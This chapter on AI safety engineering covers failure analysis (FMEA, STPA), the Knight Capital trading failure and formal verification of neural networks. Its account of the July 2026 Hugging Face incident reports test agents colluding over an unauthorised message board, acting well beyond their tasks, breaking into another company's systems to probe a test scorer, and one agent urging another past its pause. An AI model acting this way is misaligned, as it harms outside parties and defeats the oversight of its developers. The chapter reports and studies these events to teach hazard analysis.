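A target expressed as a rate can hide the problem. Suppose that one wrong order in a hundred does serious harm. In six hours the assistant seriously harms two or three patients, when its allowance for the whole year is 3.65. With ten times the throughput, it seriously harms 25 in six hours, but the yearly allowance also rises tenfold, to 36.5, so the developer can still meet the target. This is another reason to set a separate limit on large accidents.

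But faster hardware also allows more testing and quicker detection. A developer who can simulate ten times as many orders an hour gets through a year's worth in about five weeks. Pan and colleagues describe ways to speed up a test, such as running more tasks, feeding in corrupted data or making the surrounding tools fail on purpose. Automatic monitors can run on the faster hardware too. If the time to detect and stop a fault falls by the same factor as throughput rises, the harm done before the stop stays the same.

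This reply works well for faults visible in the orders themselves, such as a sudden rise in the average dose. It is weaker when a fault shows up only in patients, because faster chips do not make a blood test change sooner or a manager read an alarm more quickly. Extra tests also help little if nobody has thought to simulate the dangerous situation.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault in conventional software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, explains how it happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

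Knight's router was a program that filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. In 2003 the company stopped using one of the router's functions but left its code in place. This function used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router and did not retest the old function. If anyone had switched it on after that, it would have sent orders without stopping.

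At the end of July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had activated the old function. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old function and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes.

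The technician's small mistake did so much damage only because of two earlier decisions. The old code was harmless while nobody used its switch, and so was reusing the switch on any server that had the new code. Missing one server would have mattered much less if the counter had still worked.

Knight also had time to prevent the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the router and an error in the old function. The market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. The company ended up with positions worth billions of dollars. Assuming losses built up evenly, an automatic limit that stopped trading after one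 minute would have kept the loss to about $10 million.

Knight's engineers tried to find the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old function as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got better prices than they otherwise would have, and some got worse ones. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and called the case its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

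### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

Knight's router behaved the same way regardless of what other firms' machines were doing. But in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI changed their behavior in response to one another and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had made contact through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part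 in the attack.

The message board ran on an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. As METR understands it, the service's makers had not designed it to keep users from communicating. When agents first left each other notes there in May, they did not need to exploit any vulnerability, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. So the service was working as intended, and the agents' isolation depended on it doing something nobody had built it to do. Giving 1,200 properly isolated agents a shared message board raises the number of possible pairwise interactions to analyse from zero to 719,400.

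Once the agents were in contact, they divided up the work and passed tasks to one another, and one agent coordinated hundreds of others. METR says they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. It concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to get round.

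Agents also adopted each other's goals. In one case, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. Someone testing the first agent alone might have seen it pause and concluded that the safeguard worked.

Some of the causes were ordinary faults. The agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software and acted well outside their assigned tasks. Many of the tasks were impossible or nearly so. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses, passwords and permissions into a route that is hard to see when people assess each weakness separately.

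OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, before its incident response leaders understood the significance of the message board. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after an alarm on 19 July about its own systems. By then Hugging Face had already announced a break-in.

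That alarm came eight days after the attack began, which is a long time at machine speed. The harmful share also grew during the incident, whereas the harm-before-a-stop rule treats it as fixed. About 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July, and about 700 were attacking Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July. When agents can recruit one another, an estimate based on the first hour will be too low, and stopping them in half the time may prevent much more than half the harm.

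METR's counts are approximate. Its investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. The incident doesn't show how often OpenAI's products behave like this. According to OpenAI's own measurement after the incident, models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The evidence does establish that tests of single agents can miss a hazard that arises only when agents interact.

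### Analysing the dosing assistant

Engineers can search for hazards before an accident in several ways. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts with the parts of a system. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it could fail, the possible causes, the effect on the whole system, how people would notice the failure, and what would prevent or limit the harm.

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by dividing failures into four levels. Technical component failures, such as wrong predictions, occur in the model, its data or the supporting software. Operational loop failures occur when the system acts badly on its outputs, for example by skipping a check or repeating an action. Agentic conduct failures are actions the system is not allowed to take. Network and governance failures arise between several AI systems or in how people oversee them. One incident can involve all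 four levels, as Pan and colleagues say of cyber tests in which agents escaped their limits.

Here is one row at each level for the invented dosing assistant. A real analysis would have hundreds.

| Level | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical component | Dose too high for a patient with failing kidneys | Few such patients in the training data | Drug builds up to a poisonous level | Compare orders with kidney test results | Send these patients' orders to a pharmacist |
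| Operational loop | Same order issued twice | Hospital's computer replies late and the assistant tries again | Patient gets a double dose | Look for repeated orders | Number each order and reject duplicates |
| Agentic conduct | Assistant orders a drug it has no authority to order | Its account has too many permissions | Patient gets a drug nobody approved | Log attempts to order unlisted drugs | Block unlisted drugs outside the assistant |
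| Network and governance | A second AI system approves a wrong dose | Both systems use the same model | Wrong dose passes the check in every hospital | Pharmacists review a random sample | Base the check on something other than the same model |

Each row starts with something going wrong and works towards the hazard. The chapter *Safety* calls this a forward analysis and recommends combining it with a backward analysis, which starts from the hazard and looks for causes. But a hazard may arise even when nothing goes wrong in any single part.

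The assistant adjusts a patient's dose according to the level of the drug in her blood. At 8:00 it orders 200 mg. A pharmacist puts the order on hold to ask about an allergy, as the hospital's rules require. At noon the laboratory correctly reports that the level is low, because the patient has had no dose since the day before. The assistant has no information about the hold, so it treats the morning dose as given, calculates that her body is clearing the drug unusually fast, and orders 300 mg. Meanwhile the pharmacist has settled the allergy question and released the first order. The patient gets 500 mg in one afternoon, which exceeds the 400 mg maximum in the hospital's table.

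The laboratory, the pharmacist, the assistant and the hand-written check all did what they were supposed to do. The check passed each order because it applies to one order at a time and each was below the maximum. The pharmacist's hold, meant to protect the patient, helped cause the overdose.

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards like this one. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the main guide to using it. STPA treats an accident as a failure to control something, so the analyst asks which instructions could be dangerous and when. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the work into four steps, which would go roughly as follows for the dosing assistant.

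1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The loss to prevent is a patient's death or lasting injury. One hazard is that a patient receives more of a drug than her body can tolerate. The analyst also decides what belongs to the system, in this case the assistant, the pharmacist, the ward and the laboratory.

2. Draw the control structure, meaning who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The assistant sends orders to the pharmacist, who can hold or release them. The ward gives the drug, and the laboratory reports the patient's blood level to the assistant.

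3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each instruction, the analyst considers four possibilities. It could be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the instruction "raise the dose", one answer is that the assistant raises the dose when the ward has not yet given the previous one.

4. Identify scenarios that could lead to this. The drawing has no arrow from the ward back to the assistant, so the assistant cannot distinguish a dose the patient has received from one that is on hold.

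The result is a new safety requirement. The assistant must not raise a dose until the ward has confirmed that the patient received the previous one, and until a blood sample taken long enough afterwards shows that she needs more.

In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes a similar unsafe control action, in which a spacecraft's computer turns off the thruster in flight because its internal model of the situation is wrong. Such a model can be wrong even when the software works perfectly. Dobbe (2022), who applies Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, says a controller needs an internal model, a goal, a way to act and a way to observe the results. In the overdose example, the assistant had no way to observe whether the patient had received the drug.

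A careful team might have found the same hazard with FMEA. Pan and colleagues' version covers the connections between parts as well as the parts, so somebody could have added a row for missing information from the ward. STPA's advantage is that it makes the analyst ask about that information even when no part has failed. But if the analyst's drawing had left out the pharmacist's power to hold orders, STPA would probably have missed the overdose. As the chapter *Safety* warns, no method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

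STPA also does not estimate how often a hazard will cause harm. Leveson is sceptical of estimating such probabilities, and Dobbe follows her in preferring explicit constraints on what a system may do. That is sensible advice for designing the assistant, but somebody still has to find out whether it will cause fewer than one seriously harmful order in ten million, which a list of constraints alone cannot show.

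### Drawing the boundary of the system

The hospital's kitchen can also affect a patient's dose, since some foods change how the body handles a drug. An analyst cannot include everything. Dobbe recommends including the accident conditions that the designers can influence.

An analysis may rely on an assumption that nobody is responsible for keeping true. For example, it may assume that a pharmacist reviews unusual orders when no one has checked how many pharmacists are on duty at night. Another such assumption was that OpenAI's agents were isolated. If an accident could follow when an assumption fails, the analyst should include whatever keeps it true within the boundary of the analysis, or name someone to monitor it.

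A missing arrow is another sign. If the assistant sends an instruction out of the drawing and nothing comes back, it gets no information about the result. The analyst should also look for outputs that return later as inputs. Dobbe's example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Police make more arrests in the districts they already patrol heavily, and if developers train the software on those arrests, it will send the police back to the same places. Training the next version of the dosing assistant on the current version's orders would create a similar loop.

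Analysts should be suspicious when "human error" keeps appearing as a cause. In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, which was steering itself, failed to brake for a truck crossing the road. Dobbe notes that Tesla emphasised the driver's duty to stay engaged. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods. An analyst who counts the driver as part of the system can treat his inattention as a hazard that the designers can address, rather than as someone else's problem.

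Near misses can also reveal a boundary that is too narrow, if people ask what else could go wrong in the same way. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. The company fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders too. That year, its staff also reviewed Knight's safeguards for compliance with the market access rule. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

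Even a well-drawn boundary can become out of date. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures because their own way is more efficient. A pharmacist who reads every order carefully in January may be approving them in batches by June. If the drawing still shows a careful review, the analysis no longer reflects how the hospital works.

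## Proving what can be proved, and what a proof leaves out

Once analysts have listed a system's hazards, the developer can try to prove that some of them cannot occur. A proof covers every case in a stated range, including those nobody thought to test.

Proofs about neural networks usually show that, for every input in a stated region, the output stays in a stated set. For the invented dosing assistant, the region might be every weight and kidney test result that a hospital could record for an adult, and the set might be all doses up to 400 mg.

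### A proof small enough to do by hand

Many neural networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 2, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to work out the lowest and highest value at each step. The first ReLU gives something between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the second gives something between 0 and 1. So y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but don't settle the question, because 2 is more than 1.5.

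The bounds are loose because the method treats the two ReLUs as unrelated, although both depend on the same x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 2 in the first ReLU and at most 1 in the second. We can avoid this by splitting the problem into two cases, according to whether the second ReLU is active (its input is positive).

| Values of x | Second ReLU | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | inactive, gives 0 | x | 0 to 1 |
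| 1 to 2 | active, gives x − 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 | exactly 1 |

The true range is 0 to 1, so the claim holds. Both methods are sound, meaning they never certify a false claim. Only splitting is complete, meaning it can also certify every true claim.

Completeness can require a lot of computation. Suppose a larger network has k inputs, each with its own copy of this small network, and a later layer mixes the results. Each copy's second ReLU can be active or inactive independently of the others, so ten copies have 1,024 combinations and fifty have more than 10^15. In general, k ReLUs that could each be active or inactive can require 2^k cases. A good verifier (a program that searches for proofs) avoids most of them. In the example above, it would never split the first ReLU into two cases, because x is never negative. But no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network.

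### From collision avoidance to image recognition

An early success concerned ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its advice came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, so no number of simulations could cover them all.

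Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described Reluplex, a verifier that could handle these networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which can be active or inactive, so checking every combination would mean up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex instead searches for a counterexample, an input that makes the claim false. It writes the network as a set of linear equations, with separate variables for the input and output of each ReLU. During the search, these values may temporarily be inconsistent, such as an input of −3 with an output of 2 instead of 0. Reluplex repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. If the values satisfy every equation and every ReLU, they give a counterexample. If the search rules out every possibility, the claim is true. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to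 settle the rest.

| Claim about the advice | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| Never "clear of conflict" in one kind of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| "Strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
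| No strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

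The run time depended heavily on the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove that changing each number in one chosen input by up to 0.01 would never alter the advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest in which each problem consists of a network, a claim and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It uses refined versions of the two methods in the hand example, bounding and splitting, and runs on graphics processors. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days, now have a time limit of 116 seconds.

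The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. This suggests that a shortage of specialist programmers may not hold the field back much longer.

The 94% comes from problems that researchers propose, using networks they choose because verifiers have some hope of handling them, so it is not a success rate for neural networks in general. A few of these networks are still hard to verify. In preparing one set of problems, Kaulen ran the α,β-CROWN verifier on 60,000 claims about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 remained unanswered. Widening one of the classifiers raised its share of unanswered claims from 6.6% to 14.3%.

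These classifiers also show that making a network provable can make it less accurate. Their developers had trained them to withstand small changes to a picture in a way that a verifier could confirm. One of them labelled 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, labelled only 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. A hospital might reasonably prefer a more accurate network that has no such proof.

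Scale is the other difficulty. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and other learned numbers), and the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models can have hundreds of billions, more than a thousand times as many. One set of problems uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they are deliberately shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters.

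The claims are modest too. Most are about whether small changes to an input alter a label, or whether a number stays within limits. Proving that a language model never gives dangerous medical advice would be a different kind of task, even for a small model, because nobody has precisely defined dangerous advice.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

Some researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for proofs about transformers by first working out how the network works. Suppose a transformer has to pick the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Checking every input means running it on 64^4, or about 16.8 million, combinations. But if we know that one part of the network gives more weight to larger numbers and another part copies the number with the most weight, we can check each part separately with far fewer calculations.

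*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, proves a minimum accuracy for single-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding the network better made the proofs shorter, and the proven minimum was closer to the true accuracy when the explanation was more faithful to what the network did.

The main obstacle was the part of the network's behaviour that the explanation left out. Each component deviates slightly from its description, and a proof must allow for all the deviations pushing the answer in the same direction. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 components each deviate by 0.01. If the deviations are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.3, but a proof must assume the worst case, which is 10. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees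 about typical behaviour, but those would no longer be proofs in the usual sense.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to test whether an explanation of how a network works is accurate and simple, and cites follow-up work. But proofs about one-layer models on a toy task are far from proofs about a commercial language model, and accumulating deviations are likely to be a bigger problem in models with more components.

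### When the requirement is wrong

A proof is only as useful as the claim it proves. One ACAS Xu claim was that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so if that advice was to turn, "clear of conflict" may score badly even when the other aircraft is far away. Only someone who understood the system could decide whether the networks or the requirement needed correcting.

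In that case the requirement was too strict, and the counterexamples revealed this. A requirement that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again. For example, many proofs show that a picture's label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. A network that labels every picture "cat" meets this requirement.

The dosing assistant's check has the same weakness. It passed each of the two orders that together gave a patient 500 mg, and no further work on its proof would have revealed the problem.

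### When the model of the world is wrong

A proof about a network that interprets camera images needs a description of the images the camera might produce, and nobody can write that description. One set of competition problems involves a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers trained a second network to generate camera images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They then joined the two networks into one, with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

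This makes a proof feasible, but the proof covers only images that the second network can generate. If that network cannot generate the glare from a wet taxiway at sunset, a verifier could prove the steering safe and the real aircraft could still leave the taxiway.

A similar problem arises in verifying small networks that classify sentences, including questions that patients might ask a medical chatbot. Researchers produce variants of a sentence by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing, and use a language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers. They then draw the smallest box around the resulting points and use the verifier to try to prove that the network classifies everything in the box correctly. A patient who phrases the question in a way nobody tried may produce a point outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model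 that turned the sentence into numbers.

### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, whereas computers round. Consider this network for x from 0 to 3:

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

Suppose a program takes a number x no greater than 3, adds 16,777,216, and then subtracts 16,777,216 to get y. In exact arithmetic, y always equals x, so it never exceeds 3. But single precision, a common format for storing numbers in 32 bits, cannot represent odd whole numbers just above 16,777,216. When x is 3, the computer rounds the sum from 16,777,219 to 16,777,220, and y comes out as 4. A proof in exact arithmetic that y never exceeds 3 would be correct, but the program would still exceed that limit.

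This example is deliberately extreme. Rounding errors in real networks are usually tiny, but they can matter when an output is very close to a limit. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed this by finding inputs that broke guarantees a verifier had given for image classifiers.

Verifiers also round numbers. Exact arithmetic would have made the verifier Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it exceeded one in a million. They said these precautions increased confidence but did not guarantee that the results were correct.

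The competition's organisers had to change their rules because of rounding. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample if it broke the claim to within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another correctly "disproved" a slightly different version. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the problem's conditions exactly, and ran the network on a fixed version of the software to see whether the output broke the claim. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another computer.

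The developer can often avoid the problem by leaving a margin. In the hand example, the true maximum was 1 and the limit 1.5, so a rounding error of a millionth would make no difference. The developer still has to show that the error is smaller than the margin. For a check as simple as the dosing one, it may be easier to store doses as whole numbers of micrograms and compare them without rounding.

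### When the surroundings fail

Proven code depends on other software that may have no proof, such as the compiler that translates source code into instructions for the processor. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by writing random programs. They had used it to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers they tested, CompCert, has a proof that its main stages translate programs correctly. They found none of the other compilers' faults in those stages, but they did find faults in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover.

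Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported something similar in 2017. They examined three systems that run across several computers and had been proved correct, and found 16 bugs. Most were in the code that connected the proven part to the operating system and the network, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the proven protocols. Both studies are good evidence for proof, since it eliminated the kinds of bug it was meant to, and they also show where to look for the remaining ones.

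Neural network verifiers have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one and vibecheck had none, while an early version of a tool called Agate had 955. The true number of wrong answers may be higher, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance and can catch a wrongly reported proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

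Some of the competition's problems therefore have known answers. The organisers also hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A developer would then have to trust less software, though still some.

Dolcetti and colleagues add that most research verifies a model without the system around it, including the software that prepares its data and the tools it can use. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a proof about a single agent's outputs would not have covered the package service that the agents used as a message board.

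### What the impossibility theorems rule out

All these gaps concern what a proof means once somebody has it. Some researchers argue that mathematics also limits which proofs anyone can find.

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple claims about ReLU networks is NP-complete. Some of the competition's problems are logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, each converted into a network whose output can reach a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Computer scientists have looked for a fast general method for decades without success, and most believe that none exists.

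But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It does not imply that every network is hard to check, or even that most useful ones are, and the verifiers in the competition still solve thousands of problems. In practice, it means that a developer cannot know in advance that the verifier will finish, and needs another plan in case it does not.

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns questions about what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a dose above 400 mg. No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, a program could run an unrelated calculation and order 500 mg if the calculation ever finishes. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a program ever orders more than 400 mg could also determine whether any calculation finishes, which Alan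 Turing proved impossible.

Rice's theorem, however, applies to a verifier that must handle every program anyone could write. A developer can write a program whose safety is easy to prove, and a hospital can refuse to buy any other kind. For example, if the last line of a program replaces any dose above 400 mg with 400 mg, and nothing can bypass that line, the proof that the program never outputs a higher dose is short, no matter how complicated the rest of the program is.

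A language model with a fixed limit on input length also has only finitely many possible inputs, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Checking them all is still impossible in practice, because there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000.

The preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues more broadly that no procedure for certifying that an AI system behaves as it should on all inputs can be sound, complete and tractable all at once. A procedure is tractable if its running time stays manageable as the system grows. One half of the argument relies on NP-completeness and Rice's theorem, and the other is statistical. A tractable verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and for any such set there could be two systems, one acceptable and one not, that give identical answers on all of them. The verifier has to treat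 both alike, so it must either certify a bad system or reject a good one.

Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system is acceptable if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only for inputs between those values. A verifier that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will get the same answers from both.

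This is true of a verifier that can only try inputs. But Agarwal defines a verifier as something that receives the system itself, which in this example is just the number θ. A verifier can read θ and check whether it exceeds 0.05, and that single comparison is sound, complete and fast. The proof of the statistical half assumes that the verifier learns about the system only from the system's outputs, but the definition doesn't include this restriction. The interval method in the hand example breaks the assumption, because it covers infinitely many inputs without trying any of them.

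The preprint's experiment has a similar problem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to keep its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square, then used intervals to try to prove that it did. The proof succeeded for 49% of the square but not for 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theorem, but interval bounds are often too loose, as in the hand example. Each of the 32 ReLUs switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces. A verifier could quickly check every piece exactly. This check might even show that the claim is false, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of points.

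The statistical argument does apply to people who have no access to a model's weights. An outside auditor who can only send questions to a company's chatbot cannot prove anything about how it would answer questions nobody has asked, however well the auditor chooses the questions. This is a good reason to give auditors more access. The half of the argument based on NP-completeness also holds if P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, but only for the worst case.

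### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious programme tries to close the gap between proofs and the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that a safety guarantee have three components: a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

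The invented dosing assistant can show how this might work. Suppose the world model is that at most a quarter of a drug remains in a patient's body after 24 hours, and the specification is that the body never contains more than 400 mg. If the assistant orders 300 mg a day, the amount just after a dose can never exceed

300 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 300 ÷ (1 − 1/4) = 400 mg

This proof covers the patient as well as the software, for any number of days. It also makes clear what somebody has to measure. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail and half the drug remains after a day, the same formula gives 600 mg. The theorem is still true but no longer applies to her. A blood test could reveal the change in time to reduce the dose. Writing the assumption down is an advantage over training a network on old prescriptions and hoping it has learned something equivalent.

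Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody then has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

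Hatfield-Dodds seems right about DNA, but the objection is weaker for the dosing example, because moving the problem is worthwhile if that makes it easier to check. Doctors can measure how much of a drug remains after a day, and a cautious developer can choose a limit that holds for nearly all patients and exclude the rest.

In practice, the hospital's world model has to come from medical studies, with all their uncertainties. Supporters sometimes reply that an accurate model is possible in principle, because physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary life. But nobody can calculate a patient's reaction to a drug from the behaviour of her electrons, and even a perfect theory would require measurements of her body that no one can make.

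Developers can require an AI system to prove that each design or piece of code it produces meets a specification, and reject anything without a valid proof, instead of verifying the system itself. Finding a proof may take great skill, but a small program can check one mechanically. The result would then meet the specification even if the AI were untrustworthy. AI systems that write software and proofs quickly could also make this practical for programs that nobody would have verified by hand, including those that protect hospitals and power stations from attack.

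Proofs may therefore become much easier to produce, but that does not help developers choose what to prove. Suppose a developer asks an AI system to write a dosing program and prove that it never orders more than the maximum dose. A program that never orders anything satisfies the request. The developer would have to add that patients must get enough of the drug, and then define "enough". Harm to other people's systems is even harder to specify. An order in a valid but unusual format might trigger an undiscovered bug that crashes a pharmacy's old computer, and the developer cannot write a requirement about a bug nobody knows exists.

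Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified programs can replace machine learning at the tasks it does best. He supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks people will keep using learned systems for those tasks and will need other ways to make them safe. He still describes formal verification as a useful part of a portfolio. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far. Guaranteed Safe AI is promising where people can state the harm precisely and measure what the world model assumes, but no one has yet shown how to extend it to an assistant that talks to patients about anything they like.

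### When a proof is worth its cost

Proof best suits small components that rarely change and have one precise requirement whose violation would cause serious harm. It is especially valuable against attackers, who look for the rare input that testers missed. It is a poor use of effort if the developer replaces the component every week, since each new version needs a new proof. Dolcetti and colleagues describe verification as a one-time effort as long as the model stays the same, but many AI products change often.

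The hand-written check after the dosing assistant's network is a good candidate for proof. Suppose that without the check the assistant would cause 365 seriously harmful orders a year, and that nine in ten of them exceed the maximum in the hospital's table. A proven check that blocks those orders would probably take a few days' work and would prevent about 328 injuries or deaths a year. The remaining 36.5 harmful orders a year are still ten times the target, and the developer has to deal with them by other means. Proving something about the network itself would take far more work, and it is unclear what the developer would try to prove.

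Anyone who relies on a proof also needs to know its limits. Agarwal recommends that any safety claim state what it covers and what it leaves out, which is good advice whether or not one accepts the theorems. For the dosing check, the statement might look like this.

| What to record | Invented entry for the dosing check |
|---|---|
| Claim | No order leaves the system above the table's maximum for the patient's recorded weight |
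| Scope | Version 3.2 of the check, for recorded weights from 1 to 300 kg; it rejects all other weights and unlisted drugs |
| Assumptions about the world | The recorded weight and the table are correct |
| Assumptions about the system | Every order passes through the check, and nothing alters it afterwards |
| Arithmetic | Doses are whole numbers of micrograms, with no rounding |
| Software and hardware trusted | Proof checker, compiler, operating system and processor |
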